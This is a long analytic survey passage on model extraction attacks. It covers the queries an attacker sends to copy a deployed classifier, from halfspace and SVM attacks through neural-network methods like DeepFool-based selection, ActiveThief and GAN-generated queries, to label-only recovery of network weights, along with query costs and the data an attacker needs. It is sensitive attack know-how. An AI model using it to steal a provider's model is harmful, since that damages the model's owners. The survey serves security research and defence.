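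The same comparison implies that dimension coupling took about 717 queries to reach an error of 0.01 on the digits and about 295 on the breast cancer data. The spectral method reached an error ten times smaller with about as many queries (700 and 300). This is the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result, which may be because the victim models or the implementations differed.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared their version of adaptive retraining with Tramèr and colleagues' line searches on kernel support vector machines. Their version of adaptive retraining queries the least certain of a batch of random points.

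| Data set | Queries, line search | Test accuracy | Queries, least certain point | Test accuracy | Reduction in queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11 times |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9 times |
| Adult (census income) | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% | 227 times |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5 times |

The paper's text gives the largest reduction as 224 times, slightly less than its table implies. On three of the four data sets, the modified method was also less accurate, with error rates 3 to 5 times as high. Some of the saving on those three may come from stopping earlier. The modified method was not less accurate on the census data, but 48 queries is so few that it would help to know how accurate a copy that always gave the more common label would be.

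Decision trees took far more queries. The attacker generated random inputs and used importance-weighted active learning to choose which ones to send. This method is more likely to query an input when trees that disagree about it fit the earlier answers almost equally well. On the census data, the attack took 244,188 queries and cost about $24. An earlier attack took 18,323 queries, but it used leaf identifiers from the service. On a survey about steak, the attack took only 1,334 queries, and the copy scored 73.1% on the test data while the victim scored 52.1%. The copy therefore disagreed with the victim on at least 21% of the test inputs, which makes it a poor copy despite its higher score.

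### When the attacker can query only real points

The two halfspace algorithms are efficient only because they can query any point. An attacker who can query only a pool of n points may need on the order of n queries to learn the victim's label for all of them, even in two dimensions. Dasgupta showed this in 2004, and *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) begins with this lower bound.

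Dasgupta's example places all n points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one point from all the others. If the victim labels just one point positive, each negative answer rules out only one possibility. In the worst case, the attacker has to query nearly the whole pool.

Synthetic points make the problem easy. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the attacker queries points 1,000 units from its centre. At that distance, the victim labels nearly half of all directions positive, even if its line cuts off only one point on the circle. So two opposite queries will almost always get different labels, and about ten more locate the victim's direction precisely enough to single out the right part of a pool of 1,000 points.

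A positive seed helps too. The positive points on a circle form a single arc, so an attacker who knows one of them can find both ends of the arc by binary search, with about 20 queries for 1,000 points. But in three dimensions, one seed may not be enough. If the circle is the base of a cone and the seed is at its tip, then for every point on the circle some plane cuts off only that point and the tip. The seed is positive in every case, so its label doesn't help the attacker find which point on the circle is positive.

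These worst cases apply when the attacker must label every point correctly. An attacker who labels all the points on the circle negative makes only one mistake, which hardly matters in a large pool. If the attacker accepts an error of ε, the worst case falls to on the order of 1/ε queries, the same as for a rare interval on a line.

### Searching along known directions

Black and colleagues avoid the lower bound by assuming that the victim's normal vector is one of D known directions. They assume nothing about the points or the hyperplane's distance from the origin. A simple example is a victim that compares one feature with a threshold, where D is the number of features.

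The obvious method sorts the pool along each direction. Along the correct direction, all the negative points come before all the positive ones, so a binary search finds where the label changes. After D searches, the attacker has up to D candidate labellings, one of which is correct. The attacker takes two candidates, queries a point on which they disagree, discards the wrong one and repeats until the remaining candidates agree. This takes at most about D log₂ n + D queries.

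Black and colleagues reduce this to the order of D + log n by using each answer in all the orderings at once. For each direction, their algorithm keeps an interval in which the label must change if that direction is correct. If a point comes after the interval in one ordering and before it in another, the first ordering implies a positive label and the second a negative one, so a single query eliminates one of the two directions. When no such conflicts remain, the algorithm looks for a point that separates the likely negatives from the likely positives in every ordering. Querying around that point either settles at least a third of the remaining pool or finishes the search in one direction.

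No algorithm can improve on the order of D + log n queries in the worst case, but the constants matter in practice. With 100 directions and a million points, the obvious method takes at most about 2,100 queries. The new algorithm takes about 1,200 if every step takes its maximum.

The method is practical only for very simple victim models, because most trained linear classifiers don't have a short list of possible directions. A scorecard might have one if it adds or subtracts one point for each of a few features. With 50 features, there are 5,000 possible directions if the scorecard uses at most two and 161,800 if it uses at most three.

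Another version tolerates labels that don't fit any of the D directions, even if an adversary chooses which points have them, as long as they affect at most a share cε of the pool, where c is a small constant. With constant probability, it reaches an error of ε using on the order of min(D + log(1/ε), 1/ε) · log D queries. It runs the exact search on many small random samples, most of which contain no corrupted labels, and selects the direction that fits the most samples. A randomised binary search then finds the threshold.

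This could help an attacker whose list contains a direction close but not identical to the victim's, since the few resulting disagreements would count as corrupted labels. However, the match must be extremely close, because for an error of 5% and a failure probability of 20%, the proof allows only about 12 corrupted labels per million points.

### Favourable data and the size of the pool

Pool-based active learning may need far fewer labels on ordinary data than on points on a circle. On log-concave data, it matches the d log(1/ε) rate of the two synthesis algorithms, up to logarithmic factors, if the hyperplane passes through the origin. If the data are symmetric about the origin, such a hyperplane divides them evenly, so it can't isolate a single rare point as in Dasgupta's example.

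Moving the hyperplane away from the origin can remove most of this advantage. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that with a pool of m random points, any active learner needs on the order of d/(p log m) labels for some halfspace, ignoring smaller factors, where p is the proportion of points in the rarer class. This bound grows about tenfold when the rarer class falls from 10% of the data to 1%. An exponentially large pool would remove the difficulty, but having one is nearly equivalent to being able to query anywhere.

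An attacker who wants a precise copy also needs a large pool. If the copy and the victim disagree on a share ε of inputs, a pool much smaller than 1/ε probably contains no input on which they disagree. Once the geometric error is down to 0.0001, a pool of 10,000 evenly spread inputs would probably contain none, and no rule for choosing queries from it could reliably improve the copy further. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both give this as a reason to synthesise queries. Pool size matters less to an attacker satisfied with 99% agreement, since a few thousand inputs would contain dozens of disagreements.

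### A tiny geometric error with large consequences

The de novo results for halfspaces measure geometric error, which can be a poor guide to how well a copy works on real inputs. Suppose the victim is a fraud filter that uses two features, both measured relative to their averages. The first is a ratio, always 0.001 or −0.001. The second is an amount of money, always 100 or −100. The four combinations are equally common. The victim's label depends only on the sign of the ratio, so its normal vector is (1, 0).

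A copy has the normal vector (1, 0.0001), up to a negligible change in length. Its geometric error is about 0.0001, as small as in the 900-query attack on the digits classifier. For a transaction with a ratio of 0.001 and an amount of −100, the victim's score is 0.001 and the copy's is

0.001 − 0.0001 × 100 = −0.009.

The victim labels the transaction positive and the copy labels it negative. The amount always outweighs the ratio in the copy's score, so the copy's label depends only on the amount. The copy is therefore wrong on half of all transactions.

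The trouble is that the two features have different scales. If the attacker divides each feature by its typical size, the two normal vectors are about 84 degrees apart and the geometric error becomes 1.34, which makes the failure obvious. But the attacker needs to know those typical sizes. A modest set of unlabelled real inputs would provide them, and the attacker could then run a de novo algorithm on the rescaled features. Real data can therefore help the attacker even if every query is synthetic.

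### Data, cost and realism

The table compares the approaches for an attacker who receives only labels, without noise. ε is the kind of error listed in each row.

| Method | Data needed | Queries | Computation | Error measured | Inputs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral method | One opposite pair, which can be synthetic | About 2d ln(1/ε) in experiments | An optimisation problem for each query | Geometric | Synthetic |
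| Dimension coupling | None | Order d log(d/ε), proven | Very light | Geometric | Synthetic |
| Pool-based uncertainty sampling | A pool of at least order 1/ε | About d log(1/ε) on favourable data, order 1/ε or more at worst | A scan of the pool for each query | Generalisation | Real |
| Search along D directions | A pool and a list of directions | Order D + log(1/ε) | Polynomial time | Share of the pool mislabelled | Real |
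| Nearest-instance selection | A seed set with both classes and a dense pool | Similar to uncertainty sampling in Wang and colleagues' tests | A nearest-neighbour search for each query | Generalisation | Real |
| Local membership queries | Random examples, from a smooth distribution for the main results | Polynomial for some trees and sparse polynomials | Polynomial time for the same classes | Generalisation | Real examples with small changes |

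Synthetic inputs can look very strange. For example, a query early in dimension coupling might be a patient record in which all but two entries are zero. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether the queries from both synthesis algorithms could have come from the same distribution as the training data, using the breast cancer, census and mushroom data sets. They used Hotelling's T² test, which compares the averages of two samples across all features at once. The test rejected a shared distribution in every case, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. Real instances chosen near the boundary could also fail this test, because their average may differ from that of the data as a whole.

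Both algorithms also sent most of their queries very close to the victim's boundary. An attacker therefore doesn't need real data to make near-boundary queries against a halfspace.

None of these experiments tests Wang and colleagues' method, so they don't show how many queries nearest-instance selection would need against the same victims. If the victim is a halfspace that accepts any input, de novo synthesis would probably need fewer queries to produce a very precise copy, because gaps in the pool limit how precisely real instances can locate the boundary.

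Schumann and Rehbein's film-review experiment is somewhat closer to a direct comparison. Real sentences did better than generated ones for the same number of annotations. But even the generated sentences depended on labelled phrases and an autoencoder trained on real text, so a data-free attack could turn out quite differently.

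## Near-boundary queries against neural networks

An attacker can't solve for a victim neural network's boundary from a few crossing points, because the boundary is curved. Distance between inputs is also a poor measure of similarity. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change many pixel values without visibly changing the image. A much smaller change, chosen to mislead the network, can produce an adversarial example, an image that the network mislabels although people see no difference.

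The existence of adversarial examples implies that most natural images lie close to the decision boundary, according to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), although networks tend to tolerate random noise. Both can be true because images have many dimensions. If the boundary is roughly flat near an image with d pixel values, a step in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest step that crosses it. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the random step has to be about 55 times as long. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary without looking ambiguous, and the network may label it with high confidence.

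Calculating the exact distance from an input to a deep network's boundary is intractable. An attacker can estimate it from the victim's labels alone by searching for the smallest change that flips the label, but this takes many queries for each input. To save queries, the attacker usually estimates the distance on the current copy (often called a substitute), whose gradients are available, and relies on its boundary being similar to the victim's.

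### Estimating the distance to a curved boundary

A common way to estimate the distance is DeepFool, an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed to create adversarial examples. Suppose a two-class network labels an input by the sign of a score g(x). DeepFool treats the score as linear near x, calculates where the resulting flat boundary would be, and moves there:

x ← x − g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

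DeepFool repeats this step until the label changes, adding a small overshoot so that the point crosses the boundary. The total displacement is an estimate of the original point's distance from the boundary. With more than two classes, it makes the same calculation for each competing class and moves towards the nearest boundary.

Suppose the copy's boundary is a circle of radius 1, with g(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, and the input is (2, 0), at distance 1 from the boundary. The score is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the first step moves the point to (1.25, 0). The second moves it to (1.025, 0) and the third to about (1.0003, 0), so the estimate is within 0.001 of the true distance. On a real network the estimate can be too large, because DeepFool may miss the nearest crossing. The calculation needs only the copy, so it uses no queries.

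### Perturbing seed examples

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used a copy to generate new queries from a small seed set. They wanted to create adversarial examples that would also fool the victim, so high accuracy was not their goal. Their attacker queries the seeds, trains a copy on the answers, and creates a new input from each existing one:

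x′ = x + λ sgn(∇F_y(x)).

Here y is the victim's label for x, F_y is the copy's score for that label, and sgn replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign. The attacker queries the new inputs, adds them to the training set, retrains the copy and repeats. The set doubles each round, so n seeds become n · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds.

Every query except the seeds is synthetic. A local membership query changes a few features completely, but this method can change every pixel slightly, by λ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes accumulate if the attacker perturbs the same image again in later rounds.

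These queries may not be near the boundary. When λ is positive, a small step along the formula's direction raises the copy's confidence in the victim's label, which usually moves the query away from the copy's boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that periodically reversing the sign of λ improved the copy, and suggested this was because repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside their allowed range. Another possible reason is that the reversed steps lead towards the boundary.

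Their first victim was a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which the company MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 images. One seed set contained 150 images from the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other contained 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. Six rounds turned the 100 drawn digits into 6,400 labelled inputs, which would cost $0.64 at the Amazon price used earlier. By the same formula, the MNIST seeds would yield 9,600 inputs.

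The copy's accuracy on test digits rose from 24.86% to 81.20% with the MNIST seeds and from 18.70% to 67.00% with the drawn ones. The better copy must therefore have disagreed with the victim on at least roughly 14% of digits. Yet the victim mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with this copy, and 78.72% of those made with the other. In a test on traffic signs, the victim mislabelled adversarial examples from a copy with 60.12% accuracy at least about as often as those from copies with 71.42%. A high mislabelling rate is therefore weak evidence that a copy is faithful to the victim.

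To limit the number of queries, the attacker can stop doubling after σ rounds and add only κ new inputs in each later round. The total is then n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With 100 seeds, three doubling rounds and three rounds of 400 new inputs, the attacker makes 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. Only the copy has to be differentiable, so the method also works against victims such as decision trees, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

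Papernot and colleagues also tried querying random noise, but the copies failed to learn. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each step's direction, because noise looks nothing like a digit. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) later compared their method with querying real images chosen at random from a public collection. An MNIST victim classifier mislabelled 49.77% of the adversarial examples made with the copy trained on random real images, against 40.28% of those made with the copy trained on perturbed seeds. Random real images also did better against two other victims, by 3 and 9 percentage points.

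### Ranking real images by distance

An attacker with a pool can query the real images that appear closest to the boundary. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) proposed a method for selecting such images, DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*. In each round, the learner trains a network, runs DeepFool on a random subset of the pool, and asks for labels for the images that needed the smallest perturbations. Like uncertainty sampling, DFAL queries unmodified real images, but it measures distance in the input space instead of using the network's confidence.

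The table gives test accuracy for three of the six tested combinations of data set and network. LeNet5 and VGG8 are image-classification networks, and Quick-Draw is a collection of sketches in four classes. Uncertainty sampling here chose the images with the highest entropy, those for which the network spread its probability most evenly over the classes.

| Data and network | Labels | Random | Uncertainty | DFAL |
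|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 100 | 77.56% | 57.96% | 82.77% |
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 1,000 | 95.31% | 96.41% | 98.02% |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 100 | 78.28% | 52.77% | 84.23% |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 1,000 | 89.94% | 91.03% | 93.91% |
| Shoes and bags, LeNet5 | 100 | 95.50% | 95.78% | 94.62% |
| Shoes and bags, LeNet5 | 1,000 | 98.07% | 98.98% | 99.10% |

DFAL was better than random selection in 23 of 24 comparisons. Ducoffe and Precioso describe it as always better, but their results show an exception for the shoes and bags with 100 labels. Uncertainty sampling was worse than random selection with 100 labels in five of the six combinations, so the confidence of a network trained on few labels seems to be a poor guide to which images are worth labelling.

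However, these results don't show how much of DFAL's advantage came from choosing images near the boundary. For each image it queries, DFAL also adds the perturbed version to the training set with the same label, so it trains on about twice as many images as random selection does. In extraction, these copied labels may well be wrong, because the correct label is the one the victim would give, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ducoffe and Precioso argue that copying can't introduce wrong labels because a tiny perturbation doesn't change what an image shows, but this assumes that the correct label depends only on what the image shows. An attacker could query the perturbed images too, but that would double the number of queries.

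Image selection transferred fairly well between networks, which matters if the attacker wants to reuse the answers after changing the copy's architecture. A VGG8 network trained on 1,000 MNIST images that DFAL had chosen using LeNet5 reached 97.80% accuracy, compared with 94.46% for random images. On Quick-Draw, however, LeNet5 did no better with images chosen using VGG8 than with random ones (89.23% against 89.42%).

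Pal and colleagues' ActiveThief framework uses DFAL's selection rule for extraction, without adding perturbed images. The attacker has no data from the victim's domain and queries photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, even when the victim classifies digits. The attacker sets aside a fifth of the query budget for validation, uses a tenth for random images, and chooses the remaining queries over ten rounds.

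They compared random selection with four strategies. Uncertainty sampling and DFAL select images near the copy's boundary. K-center selects for variety regardless of the boundary, choosing the image whose predicted class probabilities are farthest from those of any image already labelled. The combined strategy uses DFAL to shortlist images near the boundary, then applies K-center to the shortlist. The table shows how often each copy agreed with the victim on the victim's test data when the victim returned only labels and the copy had the victim's architecture. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

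| Victim's data | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | DFAL | K-center | DFAL and K-center |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 91.64% | 94.64% | 95.75% | 95.80% | 95.40% |
| MNIST | 20,000 | 95.90% | 96.77% | 96.84% | 96.47% | 97.65% |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 97.36% | 97.38% | 97.80% | 97.95% | 98.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75% | 63.36% | 62.49% | 64.20% | 61.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 71.38% | 72.99% | 71.52% | 72.97% | 73.47% |
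| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82% | 76.75% | 77.00% | 78.26% | 78.36% |
| GTSRB | 10,000 | 67.72% | 67.30% | 72.71% | 70.89% | 70.79% |
| GTSRB | 20,000 | 79.49% | 80.07% | 83.43% | 83.59% | 84.29% |
| GTSRB | 30,000 | 83.84% | 85.49% | 83.98% | 85.93% | 86.71% |

With the budgets of 15,000 and 25,000 included, DFAL beat random selection in 13 of 15 comparisons, but by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. Uncertainty sampling gained 0.4 points on average, while K-center and the combined strategy each gained 1.8. Choosing queries near the boundary therefore helped a little, but slightly less than choosing them for variety alone.

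Even these small differences are uncertain. For a victim trained on IMDB film reviews, the copy's agreement with the victim under random selection fell from 78.79% to 74.70% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries. More data shouldn't make a copy worse, so chance variation may be larger than most of the gaps between strategies. Uncertainty sampling still beat random selection in 14 of 15 comparisons on text. Pal and colleagues did not test DFAL on text because DeepFool is hard to adapt to words.

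Using more queries often helped more than selecting them better. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 15,000 random queries produced a better copy than 10,000 queries chosen by any strategy. Access to the victim's probability scores helped even more. With 10,000 queries, it raised the best agreement between copy and victim from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on GTSRB.

### Generating an uncertain image

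A learner can also search for the boundary with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random vectors into images, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Searching the space of random vectors, called the latent space, is more likely to produce a recognisable image than changing pixels directly.

Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, presented the first active-learning method to use a GAN, known as GAAL. It looks for a latent vector z that minimises

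|⟨w, φ(G(z))⟩ + b|,

where G is the generator, φ turns an image into features, and w and b define the current linear classifier. The resulting image G(z) lies near the classifier's boundary, and the learner queries this synthetic image directly.

GAAL worked best when the test data differed from the training data. Zhu and Bento trained on MNIST images of 5s and 7s and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. With 250 training images, GAAL reached 76.42% accuracy, compared with 67.87% for randomly chosen real images and 70.44% for the full training set of 11,000. When they tested on MNIST itself, GAAL's accuracy began to fall after about 100 images. They suspected that the generator kept producing near-duplicates at the same part of the boundary. A learner with a finite pool eventually uses up such images and has to choose different ones.

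In *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, Mayer and Timofte (2018) repeated the MNIST test with a better GAN. GAAL beat random selection at first, but after 350 images its accuracy fell toward that of random selection. They blamed images that were too ambiguous for people to label reliably. On photographs of cars and horses, GAAL did clearly worse than random selection.

Querying a victim model instead of people would remove the unreliable labels, but near-duplicates would still waste queries. GAAL's poor results with human labellers therefore don't show how well it would work against a victim model.

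Some evidence suggests that an automated oracle helps. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) describes work on heart-valve scans in which a physics simulation labelled images generated by a GAN. Generating images in uncertain regions made labelling up to ten times more efficient than generating them at random. Like a victim model, the simulation could label images that a doctor would have found difficult, but its labels came from physics rather than a classifier's boundary.

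*Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning* (2019) criticises GAAL for never updating its generator as the classifier improves. The paper's method first selects an informative real image from the pool, then generates a synthetic image from that one.

### Retrieving a real image near the generated one

Mayer and Timofte built a method called ASAL that closely resembles nearest-instance selection. Like GAAL, it starts by generating an uncertain image, but it then queries the most similar real images in the pool. In each round, the learner does the following:

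1. It trains the classifier on the labelled images.
2. It searches the latent space for a vector whose image has high entropy, using 100 gradient steps.
3. It converts the generated image into 50 features.
4. It finds the pool image with the closest features and asks for its label.

The features in step 3 determine which images count as similar. Raw pixels are a poor choice because a shift or a change in background can separate two images that look alike. The classifier's own features would be better, since its uncertainty depends on them, but they change whenever the classifier retrains, so the learner would have to process the whole pool again in every round. The same problem removes the speed advantage of Jain and colleagues' hashing methods. Mayer and Timofte therefore used fixed features from the pixels, the GAN's discriminator or an autoencoder.

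ASAL beat random selection on eight of ten benchmarks. For MNIST 5s and 7s, it reached 98.5% with 200 labels, while random selection needed 500. For cars and horses, the autoencoder version needed about half as many labels as random selection, but the other two versions did no better than random, which shows that a poor measure of similarity can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen synthetic point.

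The two failures had different causes. When the task was to detect glasses in photographs of faces, ASAL lost its lead over random selection after 750 labels. Glasses were rare in the pool, so ASAL could match a generated face with glasses to a similar face without them. Matching with the classifier's features fixed this and made ASAL perform as well as ordinary uncertainty sampling. On the full CIFAR-10 data set, the same change barely helped. Mayer and Timofte concluded that 50,000 images were too few either to train a good GAN or to contain close matches for the images it generated.

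Uncertainty sampling over the whole pool usually did as well as ASAL or better. ASAL was faster, selecting ten images from a pool of 16 million in about 44 seconds, while a full scan took 53 minutes. Training the GAN took about 25 hours, so ASAL would need roughly 30 rounds to recover that time. An attacker who pays mainly for queries would probably do better with the full scan, unless the pool is enormous.

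### Searching along a line in latent space

A learner can also bisect in a latent space to locate the boundary without blending pixels. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (Huijser and van Gemert, 2017) uses a GAN with an encoder that converts real images into latent vectors. The learner selects a real image and draws a line through its latent vector, perpendicular to the current linear boundary. It then generates a row of images along the line and asks the oracle where the class changes. The oracle also labels the selected image.

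The classifier has to separate the labelled images, and its decision boundary has to pass close to the points where the class changed. Its training loss is the usual support vector machine loss plus the average of (⟨w, z⟩ + b)² over those boundary points z.

Most of the experiments used a support vector machine as the oracle, which makes them similar to extracting a halfspace in latent space. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve over 150 queries, so the maximum is 150. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs.

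| Data | Image label, random | Image label, uncertain | Boundary point, random | Boundary point, uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | 142.2 | 144.0 | 145.1 | 145.8 |
| SVHN, 0 or 8 | 116.2 | 118.7 | 124.7 | 124.3 |
| Shoes and bags | 140.5 | 143.2 | 145.0 | 145.4 |

Boundary points improved every score, but once the oracle provided them, it made little difference whether the learner had selected an uncertain image or a random one. This is plausible because the line leads to the boundary wherever it starts.

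The comparison is much less favourable for an attacker who needs a separate query for each label. A person can mark where the class changes in a row of images with one answer, but a victim model labels each image individually. Bisecting a row of 64 takes about six queries once the attacker knows that its ends have different labels, so finding 150 boundary points would take around 900 queries, plus those needed to check the ends. In tests by Mayer and Timofte on MNIST 5s and 7s, the method did worse than every other method they compared, even when they counted a row of eleven images as a single annotation.

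Huijser and van Gemert consider only linear classifiers. If the victim is a deep network, its boundary is probably curved in the latent space too, so a linear copy could not fit all the boundary points.

### Attacks and claims from 2025 and 2026

More recent work needs far fewer queries in some settings, though not necessarily because it targets the boundary. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into an image step by step. Its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.58% accuracy with 5,000 queries. With the same number of queries, DisGuide, an earlier method that uses no real data, reached 12.57%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Across all the data sets in this comparison, the new method beat the best earlier one by an average of 51.4% when the victim returned only labels.

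Such a large difference probably comes more from image quality than from the images' nearness to the boundary. The earlier methods train a generator during the attack, which takes many queries and can fail altogether. Comparing uncertain and random images from the same diffusion model would better test whether nearness helps.

*CITED* (2026), a paper on protecting networks that classify graph data, assumes that attackers prefer near-boundary queries and reports that an attacker must use them to copy the victim more effectively. The ActiveThief results do not support that requirement for images, since K-center selection improved on random selection without targeting the boundary.

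An attacker who wants the victim's actual weights needs to target the boundary. In a common type of network, each hidden neuron is either on or off, and the decision boundary is made of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches. An attack by Carlini and colleagues follows the boundary to find these bends, which reveal information about individual neurons. The idea is similar to Baum and Lang's search for hidden units, but the attack works on deeper networks.

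*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains why following a network's decision boundary using only labels is difficult in practice. The attacker has to estimate the boundary's direction, and a small error in that estimate can look like a bend. After a real bend, the attacker has to measure the new direction while still very close to the old piece of boundary, where mistakes are easy to make. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a trained model only with access to its internals, and they estimated the number of steps for the noise-free case. A later implementation ran from start to finish, but on an artificial model designed to make part of the attack easier. It is therefore still unknown how much work it takes to follow the boundary of an ordinary trained deep network through labels alone.

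## What data the attacker needs

Few attackers can get the data that a company used to train its model, so it matters whether near-boundary methods need it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state that the methods of Wang and colleagues and of Awasthi and colleagues do. Attackers could have any of four kinds of access:

- part of the victim's original training set, with its recorded labels
- fresh samples from the same distribution, such as records from the same hospitals that the developers never used
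- related public data, such as photographs from the web
- no data at all

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, sort earlier attacks in nearly the same way. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) divides attackers more coarsely into "distribution-aware" attackers, whose queries share content with the victim's training data, and "knowledge-limited" attackers, whose queries don't.

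### What each step requires

| Access | Opposite pair | Pool for nearest-instance selection | Examples for local queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the training set | Yes, if it has both classes | Only if the part is large | Yes, if the part is a random sample |
| Fresh samples | Yes, once the victim has given both labels | Yes, if there are enough | Yes |
| Related public data | Often | Only if it has inputs near the synthetic points | The queries work, but the guarantee covers only the public data's distribution |
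| None | Easy for a halfspace, otherwise by random search | No | No |

An opposite pair is the easiest requirement to meet. Any two inputs will do if the victim labels them differently, wherever they came from.

A pool doesn't need labels, because the victim provides them, but it needs many examples close to the points between opposite pairs. A few hundred leaked training records could supply many opposite pairs and still be too few to make a good pool. A large pool can also fail if its contents are too different from the victim's inputs. If the victim classifies retina scans and the pool is a million web photographs, the photograph nearest to a point between two scans will probably look nothing like a scan.

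The attacker can make local queries around any example. The learning guarantees, however, require random examples, because the learner counts over them to estimate how often a set of features matters. The main results also need a locally smooth distribution, which none of the four kinds of access ensures.

### Whether original training data is necessary

Neither method uses the fact that a point was in the training set, so both would run the same way on fresh samples. Wang and colleagues' learner averages labelled inputs and computes distances to real ones. Awasthi and colleagues' learner compares the oracle's answers before and after small changes.

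Fresh samples even fit the theory better than training data does. A PAC guarantee assumes a fixed target function and examples independent of it, but a trained model depends on its training data. As an extreme case, suppose a victim has memorised its training set, so it returns the recorded label for each training input and "negative" for everything else. An attacker who queries only training inputs might train a copy that recognises positive cases in general. The copy would agree with the victim on all of the attacker's data, but if 10% of new inputs are positive, it would disagree with the victim on that 10%.

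Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digit classifier is also evidence against the claim, because neither its MNIST test images nor its hand-drawn digits came from the victim's training data. Yet Atli and colleagues cite this attack as one in which the attacker has a small subset of the training set, and *D-ADD* (2025), a defence paper, describes attacks of this type in the same way. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) likewise wrote in *Knockoff Nets* that earlier work assumed the "victim's data is partly available". The conference version refers instead to partial access to the training data distribution, which is more accurate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues may have meant the same thing by "original training data".

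### What real training points would change

For nearest-instance selection, a pool of training points could be worse than a pool of fresh samples, because many training methods push the boundary away from the training data. A hard-margin support vector machine, for example, chooses the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. If every training point is at least γ from the boundary, an attacker who queries only those points can't get closer than γ, while some fresh samples may fall inside the gap.

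For opposite pairs, training points have a small advantage over new data. Models usually fit their training data better, so the recorded label of a training point is more likely to match the victim's answer. If the two match for 99% of training points and 80% of new points, both ends of a pair have the expected labels about 98% of the time with training points and 64% with new ones. But the attacker can check a pair with two queries, so this advantage matters little. Mismatches can be common on difficult tasks. One of Orekondy and colleagues' victims, which graded retina scans on a five-point scale, gave the recorded label for only 58.1% of test images.

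An attacker with the complete labelled training set might not need to query at all. In the support vector machine example, they could run the same training procedure and get the same hyperplane. For neural networks, Orekondy and colleagues found that training on the original labels gave similar accuracy to training on the victim's answers for the same images in three of their four tasks. Querying would therefore do little to improve the attacker's accuracy, though they would still need the victim's answers if they wanted to reproduce its mistakes.

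### Finding the first examples by querying

An attacker with no labelled examples can query inputs at random until both labels appear. If a class has frequency p among those inputs, finding the first example takes 1/p queries on average. For p = 0.001, this is 1,000 queries, which cost $0.10 at Amazon's price.

The number of queries needed varies widely around the average. The chance that n queries all miss the class is (1 − p)^n, so an attacker needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Finding k examples takes k/p queries on average, so an attacker who wanted five positives, the number Coleman and colleagues' experiments started with, would need about 5,000.

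Labelled data can greatly shorten this search. If the victim labels as positive 80% of the examples that the attacker believes are positive, the attacker needs 1.25 queries on average to find a positive example. At Amazon's price, this saves only about ten cents. The saving matters more for rarer classes and more expensive services. Orekondy and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries for image-recognition services. At that price, finding an example of a class with a frequency of one in a million would cost $1,000 to $2,000 on average without labelled data.

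The frequency p depends on where the attacker's inputs come from. It matches the class's natural frequency only if the attacker has real inputs, though these can be unlabelled. Suppose a victim model with 50 binary features outputs "positive" only when 20 particular features are all present. Perhaps 1% of real records have all 20, because the features tend to occur together, but only about one in a million randomly generated records do. Using unlabelled real records would reduce the average search from about a million queries to 100.

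### Gaps in the seed set

One example of each class is enough to start a search, but it may not lead the attacker to every part of the boundary. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the victim model labels them positive from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.75, and negative elsewhere. The attacker has a positive example at 0.25 and negative ones at 0.1 and 0.5. Bisection finds the edges at 0.2 and 0.3 to any precision, but all its queries lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The copy therefore labels everything above 0.3 negative, including the interval from 0.7 to 0.75, and is wrong on 5% of inputs.

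Further bisection between these seeds doesn't reduce the error. Uncertainty sampling probably doesn't help either, because it picks inputs near the copy's boundary, and the copy has no boundary near 0.7. The attacker has to find the target's boundary there without guidance from the copy. A halfspace doesn't have this problem, because its boundary is a single hyperplane with no separate pieces.

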